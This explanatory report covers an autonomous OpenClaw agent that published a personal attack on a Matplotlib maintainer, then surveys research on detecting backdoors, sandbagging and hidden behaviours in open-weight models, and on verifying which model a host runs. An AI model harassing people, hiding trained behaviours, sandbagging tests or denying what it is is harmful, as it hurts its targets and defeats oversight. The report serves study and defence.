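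The operator came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment to test whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They said they had told the agent to find bugs, fix them, open pull requests and blog frequently about its work. The agent ran in OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine and used models from several providers so that no single company could see everything it did. The operator said their own part was to send replies of five to ten words, such as "respond how you want" and "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went online. After the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it only to act more professionally, and they left it running for six days after the post without explaining why.

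They also released SOUL.md, the file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality, and Shambaugh reproduced it in The Shamblog. It opens with the statement that the agent is not a chatbot but "a scientific programming God!" The agent's instructions are to have strong opinions, resist bullying by humans or other AIs, and support free speech. But the file also includes the line "Charm over cruelty", and its section called "The Only Real Rule" opens with "Don't be an asshole." Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is. It has none of the elaborate tricks people use to get a model past its safety training, and no instruction to research or attack anyone.

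Like other OpenClaw agents, MJ Rathbun could edit this file, but nobody has shown that it did. Some of the text comes from OpenClaw's default version, which already encouraged the agent to have opinions and be resourceful, as Shambaugh notes in The Shamblog. In the rest, Shambaugh thinks several lines resemble AI writing, while others sound like a person and have spelling mistakes, such as "Your a scientific programming God!" and "1st ammendment".

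The operator's explanation doesn't fully fit this evidence. They couldn't account for the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". In a passage of their post that a Hacker News commenter quoted, they assumed that the file had changed after they connected the agent to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. But the free-speech line contains the misspelling "ammendment", the kind of mistake language models rarely make, so a person probably typed at least that part. The file also requires the agent to inform the user whenever it changes the text. Either the agent didn't change those lines, it changed them and ignored this requirement, or the operator missed or forgot the message.

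Several important parts of the story rest only on the operator's word: that they gave no order to attack, didn't read the post before it was published, and sent messages as short as they said, and that the agent switched between models and picked up ideas on Moltbook. GitHub data that Shambaugh published in The Shamblog show the agent active day and night for 59 hours. The attack came eight hours into that period. A person is unlikely to have done all that by hand, but the operator could have sent an instruction at any point.

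Two other pieces of evidence are weaker than they look. The agent commented that it received guidance about arguing with maintainers only after the incident, but in the same comment it claimed to have deployed itself. It also published a copy of SOUL.md that matches the operator's but lacks the last several lines. The operator controlled the blog where that copy appeared, so someone could still have edited or invented the text afterwards. Shambaugh acknowledges that the operator's whole account could be made up, but thinks it more likely that the agent acted without direction.

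If the file is genuine, it helps explain the tone of the attack, since an agent told to hold strong opinions and not back down is more likely to answer a rejection with an argument. It doesn't explain why the agent wrote a personal attack instead of a complaint about the policy, or why "Don't be an asshole" failed to prevent it. Even people who knew the outcome disagreed about the text. On Hacker News, one commenter found nothing nefarious in it, and another called it malicious from its opening line. A third offered a plausible but untested explanation, that developers train models to object to discrimination and the grandiose lines led this one to treat a routine rejection as discrimination.

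Some of the instructions that mattered were not in SOUL.md. The operator says the orders to keep a blog and to respond without asking came in separate messages. These orders gave the agent a place to publish and removed the point at which a person might have stopped it. If the operator had posted SOUL.md on the first day, Matplotlib's maintainers still could not have learned from it that nobody was reviewing what the agent published.

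Shambaugh also hasn't established which model was running that night. He believes that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post if asked on their websites, which would make the choice of model important. Separating the file's effect from the model's would take a controlled comparison. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran one with thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook. They varied the personality file, the model and the file of operating rules, kept a default agent as a baseline, and observed about 400 sessions per agent over a week.

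MJ Rathbun was only one agent. Its operator says its model kept changing, and its personality file may have been changing too. To repeat what happened, a researcher would need to know which model and which version of the file the agent was using when it wrote the post. Shambaugh publicly asked for the file's history before the operator came forward. The operator has since deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026).

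## What can be learned from downloadable weights, and can inspection rule out hidden behaviour?

The aquarium forum's administrators named an open-weight model, so any member can download the weights that the bot should be running on. A member who opens the files to look for the bot's views on copper will find large grids of numbers, each labelled with its place in the model, such as the twelfth layer, but not with what it does. To produce a token, the software converts the text into lists of numbers and multiplies them by one grid after another. Whatever the model has learned about shrimp involves many weights, most of which also affect its replies on other subjects, so no single entry corresponds to a rule such as "warn about shrimp".

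Programmers write code in named pieces, and another programmer can usually work out what each piece is for, even when the code is as long as a model's list of weights. Training repeatedly adjusts all the weights together towards values that predict text better or earn higher ratings, and nobody records why a particular weight has the value it does. People therefore learn about a model mostly by running it, and having the weights lets them choose how to run it.

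### What a copy of the weights permits

A downloader can check that the files are the right ones by comparing hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. If the developer publishes the hashes of a release, a member can compute them from her own copy, and a match rules out damage or tampering after release. An operator who runs a version compressed by volunteers has to publish that version's hash, because compression changes the files. A match shows only which files she has, not whether the model has a hidden flaw or which files the forum's host has loaded.

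The copy also stays the same, whereas a provider can withdraw a hosted model or change it without notice, as happened in the Reddit forum experiments. A member who keeps the files on her own disk could load the same weights in two years, paste in version 4 of the prompt and ask about the spotted fish again.

She could also ask a thousand times with the shrimp line in the prompt and a thousand times without it, and replace the invented effect in the earlier example with a measured one. The measurement would apply to her copy, which lacks the forum's memory and care guides unless the administrators share those too. If they announce a move to a newer model, she can ask both models the same questions before the change.

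Only someone who controls the running model can record or alter its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which an AI agent compared activations from before and after fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. The agent inferred the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than methods that only prompt the model. This comparison needs both sets of weights, which some developers release. For example, the European Open Source AI Index's entry *Mistral Large 3* lists a base version of the French company Mistral AI's model alongside the finished one.

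### Who has the hardware

Mistral AI's next large model shows how much equipment this can take. The company put the weights of Mistral Large 4 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 29 October 2026, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The model has about 1.05 trillion parameters, which are its individual weights. Storing each in 16 bits takes two bytes, and storing each in 4 bits takes half a byte:

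$$1.05\times10^{12}\times 2\ \text{bytes} = 2.1\ \text{TB} \qquad 1.05\times10^{12}\times 0.5\ \text{bytes} \approx 0.53\ \text{TB}$$

The real 4-bit version is larger, at about 610 GB according to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026). Formats of this kind also store scaling factors and usually keep some weights at higher precision. The computer needs additional working memory, which grows with the length of the conversation.

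The model uses only about 52 billion of its parameters for any one token. Most of its parameters are in 128 specialised sub-networks, and it uses four of these at each step, plus one that is always active. This saves computation but not much memory, because the next token may need a different four.

Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that Mistral asks for four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 data-centre processors to run the 4-bit version. A typical gaming computer has 16 to 32 GB of main memory and a graphics card with about a dozen more. Volunteers have compressed the model further, to roughly 300 GB at about two bits per weight, and the Hugging Face team ran Large 4 on a single Apple computer with 512 GB of memory at about 15 tokens a second. That must have been one of the heavily compressed versions, since 610 GB wouldn't fit. Lautier points out that nobody has published a measure of what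 such compression loses, so a member who tests a two-bit copy can't be sure that it has the same faults as the forum's bot.

Small models are much easier to check. Mistral AI's *Mistral 3* announced a range that includes models of 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

| Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Machine for the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 trillion (Mistral Large 4) | 2,100 GB | 525 GB (610 GB as released) | four data-centre processors |
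| 14 billion | 28 GB | 7 GB | gaming computer with a 12 GB graphics card |
| 3 billion | 6 GB | 1.5 GB | ordinary laptop |

The administrators' choice of model therefore also determines how many members could test it at home. A large forum probably has dozens of members whose machines can run a 14-billion-parameter model. To test Large 4, members would have to rent equipment or find a university or company willing to do it. The smaller model may give worse advice about fish, though, and most communities will reasonably care more about that. Studying activations takes more skill than running the model, and often needs extra software that researchers have to train separately for each model.

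### What interpretability can establish

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it processes text. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a mixture of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name, such as "criticism of government". The name is an interpretation of those examples, so it can be wrong or too narrow.

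*LLM Forensics* (2026) used this tool to study backdoors, which are behaviours trained into a model that appear only when a particular trigger is present. The models had 1 and 8 billion parameters, and a fixed sequence of tokens made them continue an English text in French or German. The features almost perfectly separated prompts containing this trigger from translation requests and other ordinary text.

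But the features that detected the trigger did not always control the switch of language. The team could suppress the switch by turning off certain features in the stream of activations that runs from layer to layer, and could cause it without the trigger by turning others on. This is progress because it shows separate parts of the mechanism and lets researchers intervene in them. However, the models were small, the behaviour was harmless, and the researchers knew the trigger from the start. A forum member who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger won't know which inputs to compare.

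A linear probe is a simpler tool that needs less knowledge. Researchers fit a formula to the activations from labelled examples so that it gives a score for, say, deception. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews experiments in which probes detected that a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Their reported AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, was above 99%. Some of these probes worked even though they were fitted to examples that did not contain the trigger.

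A probe of this kind would be most useful on the live bot, because it reacts when the trigger arrives. If a member runs one on her own copy and never types the trigger, it has nothing to detect. The host would have to run it on every message, and if triggers are rare, most alarms could be false even at a low false-alarm rate. For example, if one reply in 10,000 is bad and the probe wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it raises about 100 false alarms for each bad reply.

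### Blind searches for planted behaviour

Researchers can test how well inspection works by planting a behaviour in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise of this kind led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability in a test. One team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Two did worse on certain tests unless a password appeared in the input. The other three performed normally but had distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

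A second team of three or four people had to identify the sandbaggers. They could question the models, read transcripts of the tests and record activations, and they had a weaker model, known to be honest, for comparison. After 160 person-hours they had classified one of the five models correctly, having caught one sandbagger, missed the other and labelled all three honest models as sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, which is below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

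Training was the best method tested. Training on a single correct worked answer restored the sandbagging models' full performance. It also improved some of the honest models, though, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that one team and a handful of models can't give a reliable success rate. The model builders were also trying to defeat the searchers, so flaws that arise by accident may be easier to find. The false accusations are a more useful warning for a community, because anyone who looks for hidden behaviour in a bot will find oddities, and these specialists could not tell the harmless ones from the planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier, more successful exercise in which three of four human teams found a planted objective.

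*AuditBench* uses an AI agent to search for hidden behaviours, so that others can repeat the exercise. It consists of 56 versions of the same Llama model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours and further training not to admit to it. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show in almost every conversation, while others are narrow, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could set the model's system prompt and talk to it, and usually had one extra tool. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each run, which counted as a success if any of them was right.

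The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. In that tool, another model writes a varied set of openings, and the model under investigation continues each one as plain text, without the chat template's markers. The continuations can contain material from training that the model has learned not to mention in its replies. Although the tool doesn't look at activations, a member who can only message the forum's bot couldn't use it, because the harness and the host add the template. She could leave the template out if she ran her own copy of the weights.

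Tools that read or altered activations helped less. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. One tool meant to steer models towards honesty lowered the overall rate to 22.3%, because their outputs began to include false admissions of faults, which misled the agent. On the models that were hardest to audit, success averaged 22.2% across all the tools, and none beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

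An internal tool could make a large difference in individual cases. One model argued against AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs using conversation alone. With a sparse autoencoder, it found features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which suggested what to ask about, and it succeeded in 8 of 16. Two of the tools that work from text alone did better still, with 15. In another case, the planted behaviour was faking solutions to impossible coding problems. The features pointed clearly to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

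These rates may be too low for audits today, because Haiku 4.5 was a small model from 2025 and a stronger investigator would probably do better. They may also be too high, because ten guesses are generous and the planted behaviours came from narrow fine-tuning, which may leave clearer traces than ordinary training. All 56 models had something to find, so the test did not measure whether the agent could recognise a clean model, which is what a community would most like help with.

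### Why clean tests say little about a rare trigger

A member who can't examine activations can still ask a great many questions. Suppose she puts $n$ independent questions to her copy and gets no bad reply. By the same arithmetic as for the bot's 300 replies a year, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$ if the true failure rate is $p$. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time is the solution of

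$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the 95% upper bound, so after 3,000 clean replies she can say the failure rate is probably below 0.1%. This is valuable for everyday faults and takes only computing time.

The bound applies to questions chosen in the same way as those in the test. Suppose the model recommends a fatal dose of copper whenever a message contains a certain phrase, and one ordinary message in ten million contains it. Her 3,000 questions have a 99.97% chance of missing the phrase, and she would need about 30 million to have a 95% chance of including it by accident. Her conclusion that fewer than one ordinary message in a thousand gets a bad reply is true, but it doesn't protect against someone who knows the phrase and can produce the bad reply every time.

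*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a small experiment that shows the problem. The researchers had a model whose backdoor was triggered by text with an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise. They let it generate 512 pieces of text at random to see whether the trigger would appear. Only one was related to the backdoor, a plain question about the title of a Harry Potter book, and it would not have set the backdoor off. By the formula above, finding no triggers in 512 samples puts the trigger's frequency in such text below about 0.6%, which is correct but does not rule out a backdoor.

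Well-chosen questions can work much better than random ones if the trigger is a subject someone might think of. One model in *AuditBench* gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and treated everyone else normally. The agent testing it rarely discovered this in conversation. When a tool made the model write the next user's message instead of a reply, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent then identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. Members of an aquarium forum could likewise list the medicine brands, shops and rival forums that somebody might want the bot to favour, and test each one, but they couldn't list every meaningless password that might be a trigger.

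### The proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some settings even a cleverer search can fail to find hidden behaviour. They studied classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key, and anyone with the key can get an application approved by changing it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount.

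Their first result covers any classifier, but it assumes that the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions, and that nobody can forge a digital signature without the signer's key. Under these assumptions, the company can plant a backdoor so that nobody without the key can feasibly find even one application on which the altered classifier and the original disagree, however carefully they choose which applications to test.

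The second result holds even if the bank can inspect everything, including the weights and the training data. The dishonest company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. This result is stronger than the first but applies to far fewer systems, namely a method called random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. It depends on the assumption that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems, such as finding faint hidden patterns in random data.

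Neither result proves that a backdoor in a large language model would escape someone who holds the weights. The first assumes an inspector who can't see the weights, and the second covers networks far simpler than Mistral Large 4. The 2022 paper's summary, that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", is broader than what the paper proves for inspectors with full access. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) narrow the gap somewhat in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, where they claim to extend the stronger result to image classifiers of the kind people use. They also describe an existing construction for language models as impractical.

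These theorems mean that nobody can promise a general test that exposes every backdoor from questions and answers alone. However, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that people can sometimes make a backdoor harmless without finding it. Their method depends on mathematical structure in the correct answers, which advice about sick fish is unlikely to have, so the result offers a forum little direct help.

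### What detectors catch and miss

Much of the work on backdoors in language models builds on *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to behave differently when a trigger appeared, and found that this behaviour persisted through the safety training developers normally use. Researchers have since made progress on both detection and removal. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a specialised form of training that removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested, without knowing the trigger. Such training changes the weights, however, so an operator who uses it has to publish the new weights if members are to check the model the operator runs.

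In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* presented research towards a practical backdoor scanner for open-weight models. The scanner relies on the fact that models tend to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor. It prompts the model to produce text, looks for recurring fragments, and ranks them by how strangely the model behaves when they are present. This doesn't require advance knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour.

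*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 (87.8%) of 41 models with a backdoor that always produces the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. On a harder task, in which the backdoor made the model write insecure code in varying forms, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models.

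A clean scan cuts the odds that a model has a fixed-output backdoor to about an eighth of what they were, if the backdoor resembles those in the test. The scan raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a sample that small is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and Mistral Large 4 has 75 times as many.

The scanner also depends on there being a trigger phrase to find. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a released scanner of this type on 18 models poisoned to give biased output on certain tasks, without any explicit trigger phrase. The scanner flagged none of them. Its median score was slightly lower for the poisoned models than for the clean ones, so a stricter threshold wouldn't have helped. Yet fragments of the biased content appeared in the text it extracted from all 18, and a person who knew what sort of bias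 to expect might have noticed them.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes the broadest of these tests, with about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The searcher is in roughly the position of a well-equipped community, with the weights and knowledge of what kind of bad behaviour to worry about, but no training data, no clean version of the model, and no certainty that a backdoor exists.

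One method in *ToxScreen* found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. It added each of about 24,000 candidate tokens to some 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour followed. But the researchers had included the real trigger among the candidates. Without that help, a searcher would have to assume that the trigger is a single token and try the whole vocabulary. Testing the 24,000 candidates already takes 3.6 million replies per model, and testing every pair of them would take about 86 billion.

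Three other methods for constructing the trigger from the weights never recovered it. They repeatedly produced strings that make a model ignore its safety training in general. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. They add that a model is suspicious if such strings work on it unusually easily, so a searcher can treat this as a warning even without finding the trigger.

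Some of the *ToxScreen* models had no trigger phrase either. They became hostile about a famous person whenever that person was the subject, even in answers to neutral questions about the person's company. A forum is fairly well placed to catch this behaviour, because its members know which names come up in their conversations and can read the replies. Technical detectors are better suited to arbitrary phrases, which members would never guess. A careful community would want both checks, though clean results from both would not rule out a trigger that neither had covered.

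### What training data and code would add

An outsider with only the weights has to infer what a model was trained on from how it behaves. With the training data, people could check directly. If the aquarium bot kept praising one brand of copper treatment, a member could search the data for the brand and see whether the praise came from thousands of ordinary forum posts or from a batch of near-identical advertisements. She could also search for phrases that recur next to odd answers. In most of the *ToxScreen* models, one in ten of the fine-tuning examples was poisoned, and a simple count of unusual phrases might well have exposed the trigger in many of them. A real attacker would presumably poison a smaller share of a much larger dataset.

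The training code would show how the developer filtered and ordered the data and what the later stages of training rewarded. With the code and the data, a well-funded group could remove the suspicious material, train again and compare the two models. Searchers in *ToxScreen* had no such clean model. Few people could afford to make one at the largest scale, since according to Lautier, Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips. Repeating only the fine-tuning is much cheaper, and a university group could do it for a small model if the developer released the examples.

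The European Open Source AI Index found no information about the data used for Mistral Large 3's main training or fine-tuning. A community that wants to trace a model's behaviour to its training data therefore has a reason to choose a fully open model such as OLMo.

A published dataset may also be incomplete. Hughes and colleagues withheld the data from their searchers partly because an attacker might have deleted the poisoned examples. A reader could not see that such examples had been left out of a release. Retraining on the published data might reveal the omission, because the new model would lack the behaviour, but only if the testers already knew how to trigger it in the original.

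Even complete and honest training data would not rule out every backdoor, because the one in the stronger result of Goldwasser and colleagues comes from the trainer's random numbers. In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply those numbers, or several parties could generate them together, and that the trainer could then prove it had used them. These steps have to happen during training, so they cannot be added to a model that is already available for download.

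## How can members test whether the disclosed model and prompt are in use?

The simplest test is to ask the bot. A member of the aquarium forum could message it "Which model are you, and what are your instructions?" and compare the answer with the administrators' post. The answer is weak evidence, because the model generates it only from its training and its input and cannot check which file the host loaded.

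### What the bot's own answer is worth

An easier question for a chatbot is whether it is an AI at all. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) tested six text models with 20 versions of that question under 35 system prompts, repeating each combination ten times for a total of 7,000 replies per model. With a plain "helpful assistant" prompt, most of the models said they were AI almost every time. When the prompt gave the model a persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, the rate fell below 50% for most of them. When the prompt ordered the model never to say it was an AI, the rate was below 1.5% for all six. With "Always disclose you are AI when asked" added to such prompts, the rate was still below 25%.

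Gausen and colleagues counted evasive answers as failures, so the low rates under a persona don't mean that the models always claimed to be human. The test covered single questions in English, and several of the models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, are now old. The researchers also wrote the prompts themselves and did not test live community bots. Still, many community bots have a persona, so members may not get a straight answer to a direct question.

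Members can ask the agent which model it is, but a model can give its name only if the developer taught it the name in training or somebody put the name in its input. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked four open-weight models about their identity, 500 times each. The models gave only their family and developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. When the team asked for the model's size or number format, the success rate was below 5%. A host that replaced a large model with a small one from the same family would therefore pass this test.

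An operator can also prompt a model to misidentify itself. Cai and colleagues gave three models from other developers a prompt saying they were Meta's LLaMA. The models generally identified themselves as LLaMA, though some occasionally named their real developer.

The bot can report its prompt more reliably than it can identify its model, because the prompt is in its input and it can copy the text. But the aquarium bot's prompt is also posted at the top of the help section, where the bot's own search might find it. If the bot recites version 4 word for word, the text has reached the model, but possibly through search rather than as its prompt. The bot may also have left out another instruction, perhaps because that instruction tells it to keep quiet.

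### Comparing replies with a reference copy

Members can compare the bot's ordinary replies with those of a reference copy, which runs the disclosed model and prompt on a machine they control. This is a better test than relying on what the bot says about itself. The replies may differ even if the bot uses the disclosed model and prompt, because the software draws tokens at random. Cai and colleagues found that even with the randomness switched off, replies from commercial hosts never exactly matched those from their own copies across 100 questions. Different hardware and software round numbers slightly differently, which can change a token and, with it, the rest of the reply.

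The checker therefore has to compare the range of each system's replies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, showed how to do this with a few hundred short texts. They chose 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and collected an average of ten continuations per prompt from the service and ten from the reference copy, with the same settings. They then measured similarity within each group and between the two groups by counting the positions at which two replies to the same prompt had the same token or character.

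From these similarities they computed the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It is the average similarity between two reference replies, plus the average similarity between two service replies, minus twice the average similarity between a reference reply and a service reply:

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(r,r')] + \mathbb{E}[k(s,s')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(r,s)]$$

Here $r$ and $r'$ are replies from the reference copy, $s$ and $s'$ are replies from the service, $k$ is the similarity of a pair, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all such pairs.

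As an example, consider only the first word of each reply to the question about copper and shrimp. Suppose the reference copy begins with "No" 90% of the time and the bot 60% of the time, and both otherwise begin with "Yes". Two reference replies match with probability 0.82, two bot replies with probability 0.52, and one of each with probability 0.58. The MMD is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. If both systems began with "No" 90% of the time, it would be zero.

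The MMD is rarely exactly zero in a real sample, even if the systems are identical, so the last step is to find out how large a value chance would produce. The checker pools all the replies, splits them at random into two groups and recomputes the MMD, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. If the original MMD is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the service fails the test. A service that uses the disclosed model and prompt will still fail about 5% of the time.

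The test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference. Gao and colleagues found a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of five models. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a host recognise its own output.) They compared tokens, but forum members see only characters, which makes detection harder. The results below come from comparing characters in 250 replies from each side, for a host that claims to run Llama 3.1 8B.

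| What the host runs instead | Share of tests that detect it |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% |
| OLMo 7B | 100% |
| the same model compressed to 4 bits | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, the previous version | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% |
| the same model with a watermark | 32% |
| the same model compressed to 8 bits | 7% |

The test almost never misses a model from another family, but it flags 8-bit compression barely more often than it flags an honest host. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This would help members detect whether an operator had secretly trained the bot further, for instance on advertisements.

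### What hosts were running in 2024

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies that offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven services gave replies that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released. The team accepted a match with either the 32-bit or the 16-bit version, so a host did not fail just for using the common 16-bit format. All of Perplexity's services failed, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every test. The team disclosed that one of its members, Liang, co-founded Together AI, and it shared no results with any host before publication.

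A failed test did not show why the replies differed. Perplexity's replies were less varied than the reference copy's, possibly because of different sampling settings. But some differences were large. On the Wikipedia task, replies from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect replies.

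The results also depended on the prompts. Fireworks' Llama 3.1 8B passed on Wikipedia snippets but failed on coding problems and general chat requests, so questions from the forum are a better test of a forum bot than a standard set. The survey is now out of date, since hosts have had two years to change their software and most communities will have moved to newer models. It is still evidence that well-known companies ran the same weights differently, and that outsiders could detect this for less than a dollar per test.

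### Tests that look like ordinary traffic

A dishonest host can watch for the same 25 prompts being sent repeatedly and answer those from the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025; presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference) describes a method that sends each question to the service only once.

The checker takes 100 questions that real people have asked chatbots. The service answers each one once, and the reference copy answers each one 100 times. The checker then gives every reply a score for how predictable the reference copy finds it. At each point in a reply, the reference copy ranks all the tokens that could come next from most to least likely. The score is the average of the logarithms of the ranks of the tokens that actually appear. The last step is to find where the service's reply falls among the 100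 reference replies to the same question:

$$u_i = \frac{\text{lower reference scores} + V_i \times \text{tied reference scores}}{100}$$

Here $V_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the service runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so the 100 values of $u_i$ should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The service fails the test if the values bunch up, as they would if its replies were usually less predictable than the reference copy's.

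Zhu and colleagues varied the share of substituted replies from none to all and averaged the detection rate over that range. For models compressed to 4 bits, the average was between 0.39 and 0.64, higher than the MMD test's in all three cases. For 8 bits, it was between 0.05 and 0.13. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would average 0.05 even if it could not detect substitution at all. Zhu and colleagues have not checked whether a host could still recognise the test.

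They also tried both methods on live services. The hosts Nebius and Novita each offered Llama 3.2 3B, and the new test flagged them in more than 96% of trials. It flagged the same model only 9% of the time when the team ran it on a different type of graphics card, so different hardware is unlikely to explain the result. Hugging Face's version of a Mistral model failed the MMD test every time but usually passed the new one. The team suspects the service was dropping the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position. When they put the space back, the MMD test flagged the model only 21% of the time. A harness that tidies a bot's replies before posting them could cause the same false alarm.

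### Substitutions that are hard to detect

Cai and colleagues found that a dishonest host could often escape detection with small changes. Classifiers trained to tell the replies of four models from those of their 8-bit versions did no better than guessing. When only one reply in five came from the 8-bit version of a large model, the MMD test's detection rate was no higher than its false-alarm rate. Exam-style benchmarks also failed to expose the substitution, because compression hardly changed the scores. Llama 3 70B averaged 78.2% on a broad knowledge test, and its 8-bit version averaged 77.8%.

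Those benchmark scores also suggest that missing 8-bit compression in a test may not matter much to members. But an average score can hide a weakness on particular questions, and a forum's members would care more about the copper question than about general knowledge.

Some hosts return token probabilities along with the text, and Cai and colleagues found these more revealing. But many hosts don't provide them, and the probabilities vary slightly with hardware and software even when the model is the same. The team concluded that no software test available to users works reliably against a determined host, and considered hardware attestation a stronger alternative.

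Complete swaps are easier to catch, and a recent test for them costs very little to run. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. The team asks five questions 50 times each and compares the counts with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted service. They combine the five comparisons so that a strong difference on one question counts even if the other four match.

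The test covered every pairing of 16 models, including current ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, and detected most swaps reliably. For the four models in the cost analysis, an audit large enough to get more than 99.5% of decisions right cost between $0.003 and $0.048. Members don't need to run the disclosed model themselves if a trustworthy service offers it. However, all the swaps were between different models, so the figures don't cover compressed versions of the same model. A host would also easily notice someone asking for a random number 50 times.

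### The audit of shadow APIs

Some services resell access to well-known models without the developers' permission. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services shadow APIs. It identifies 17, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and audits three of them in depth. All three offered the same eight models, giving 24 combinations of model and service. The team sent chosen questions to each combination and looked for the known model with the most similar answers. For 11 of the 24 (45.83%), the best match was not the model the service claimed to sell. On two services, for example, answers sold as GPT-5 most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

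In a trial on endpoints whose real models the team knew, this method wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. At that rate, it would wrongly flag fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints on average, so chance is unlikely to explain 11 flags. Four of the 11 don't look like fraud, because the best match was a larger or newer model from the same company, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini, and a reseller has little reason to give customers more than they paid for. Two of these four were Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the method seldom confused those two models in the trial. The other two involved pairs of OpenAI models that the trial did not cover, so those matches may be mistakes.

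The rate doesn't apply to the hosts that communities use. Six of the eight models were proprietary, and the other two were DeepSeek's, which the team counts as open source. The team also defined shadow APIs to exclude services that document where their models run, and chose the three for their popularity and range of models. A company that openly rents out machines to run an open-weight model offers a different service. The result is a warning to operators who buy cheap access from anonymous sellers, because they could unknowingly post a false model name.

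In the same audit, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on medical exam questions through Google's own service and about 37% through each of the three resellers. Yet the identity check matched all three resellers to Gemini 2.5 Flash, two of them about as closely as Google's service. Zhang and colleagues don't know the cause. Members who relied on the identity check would have accepted a service that got most of the medical questions wrong.

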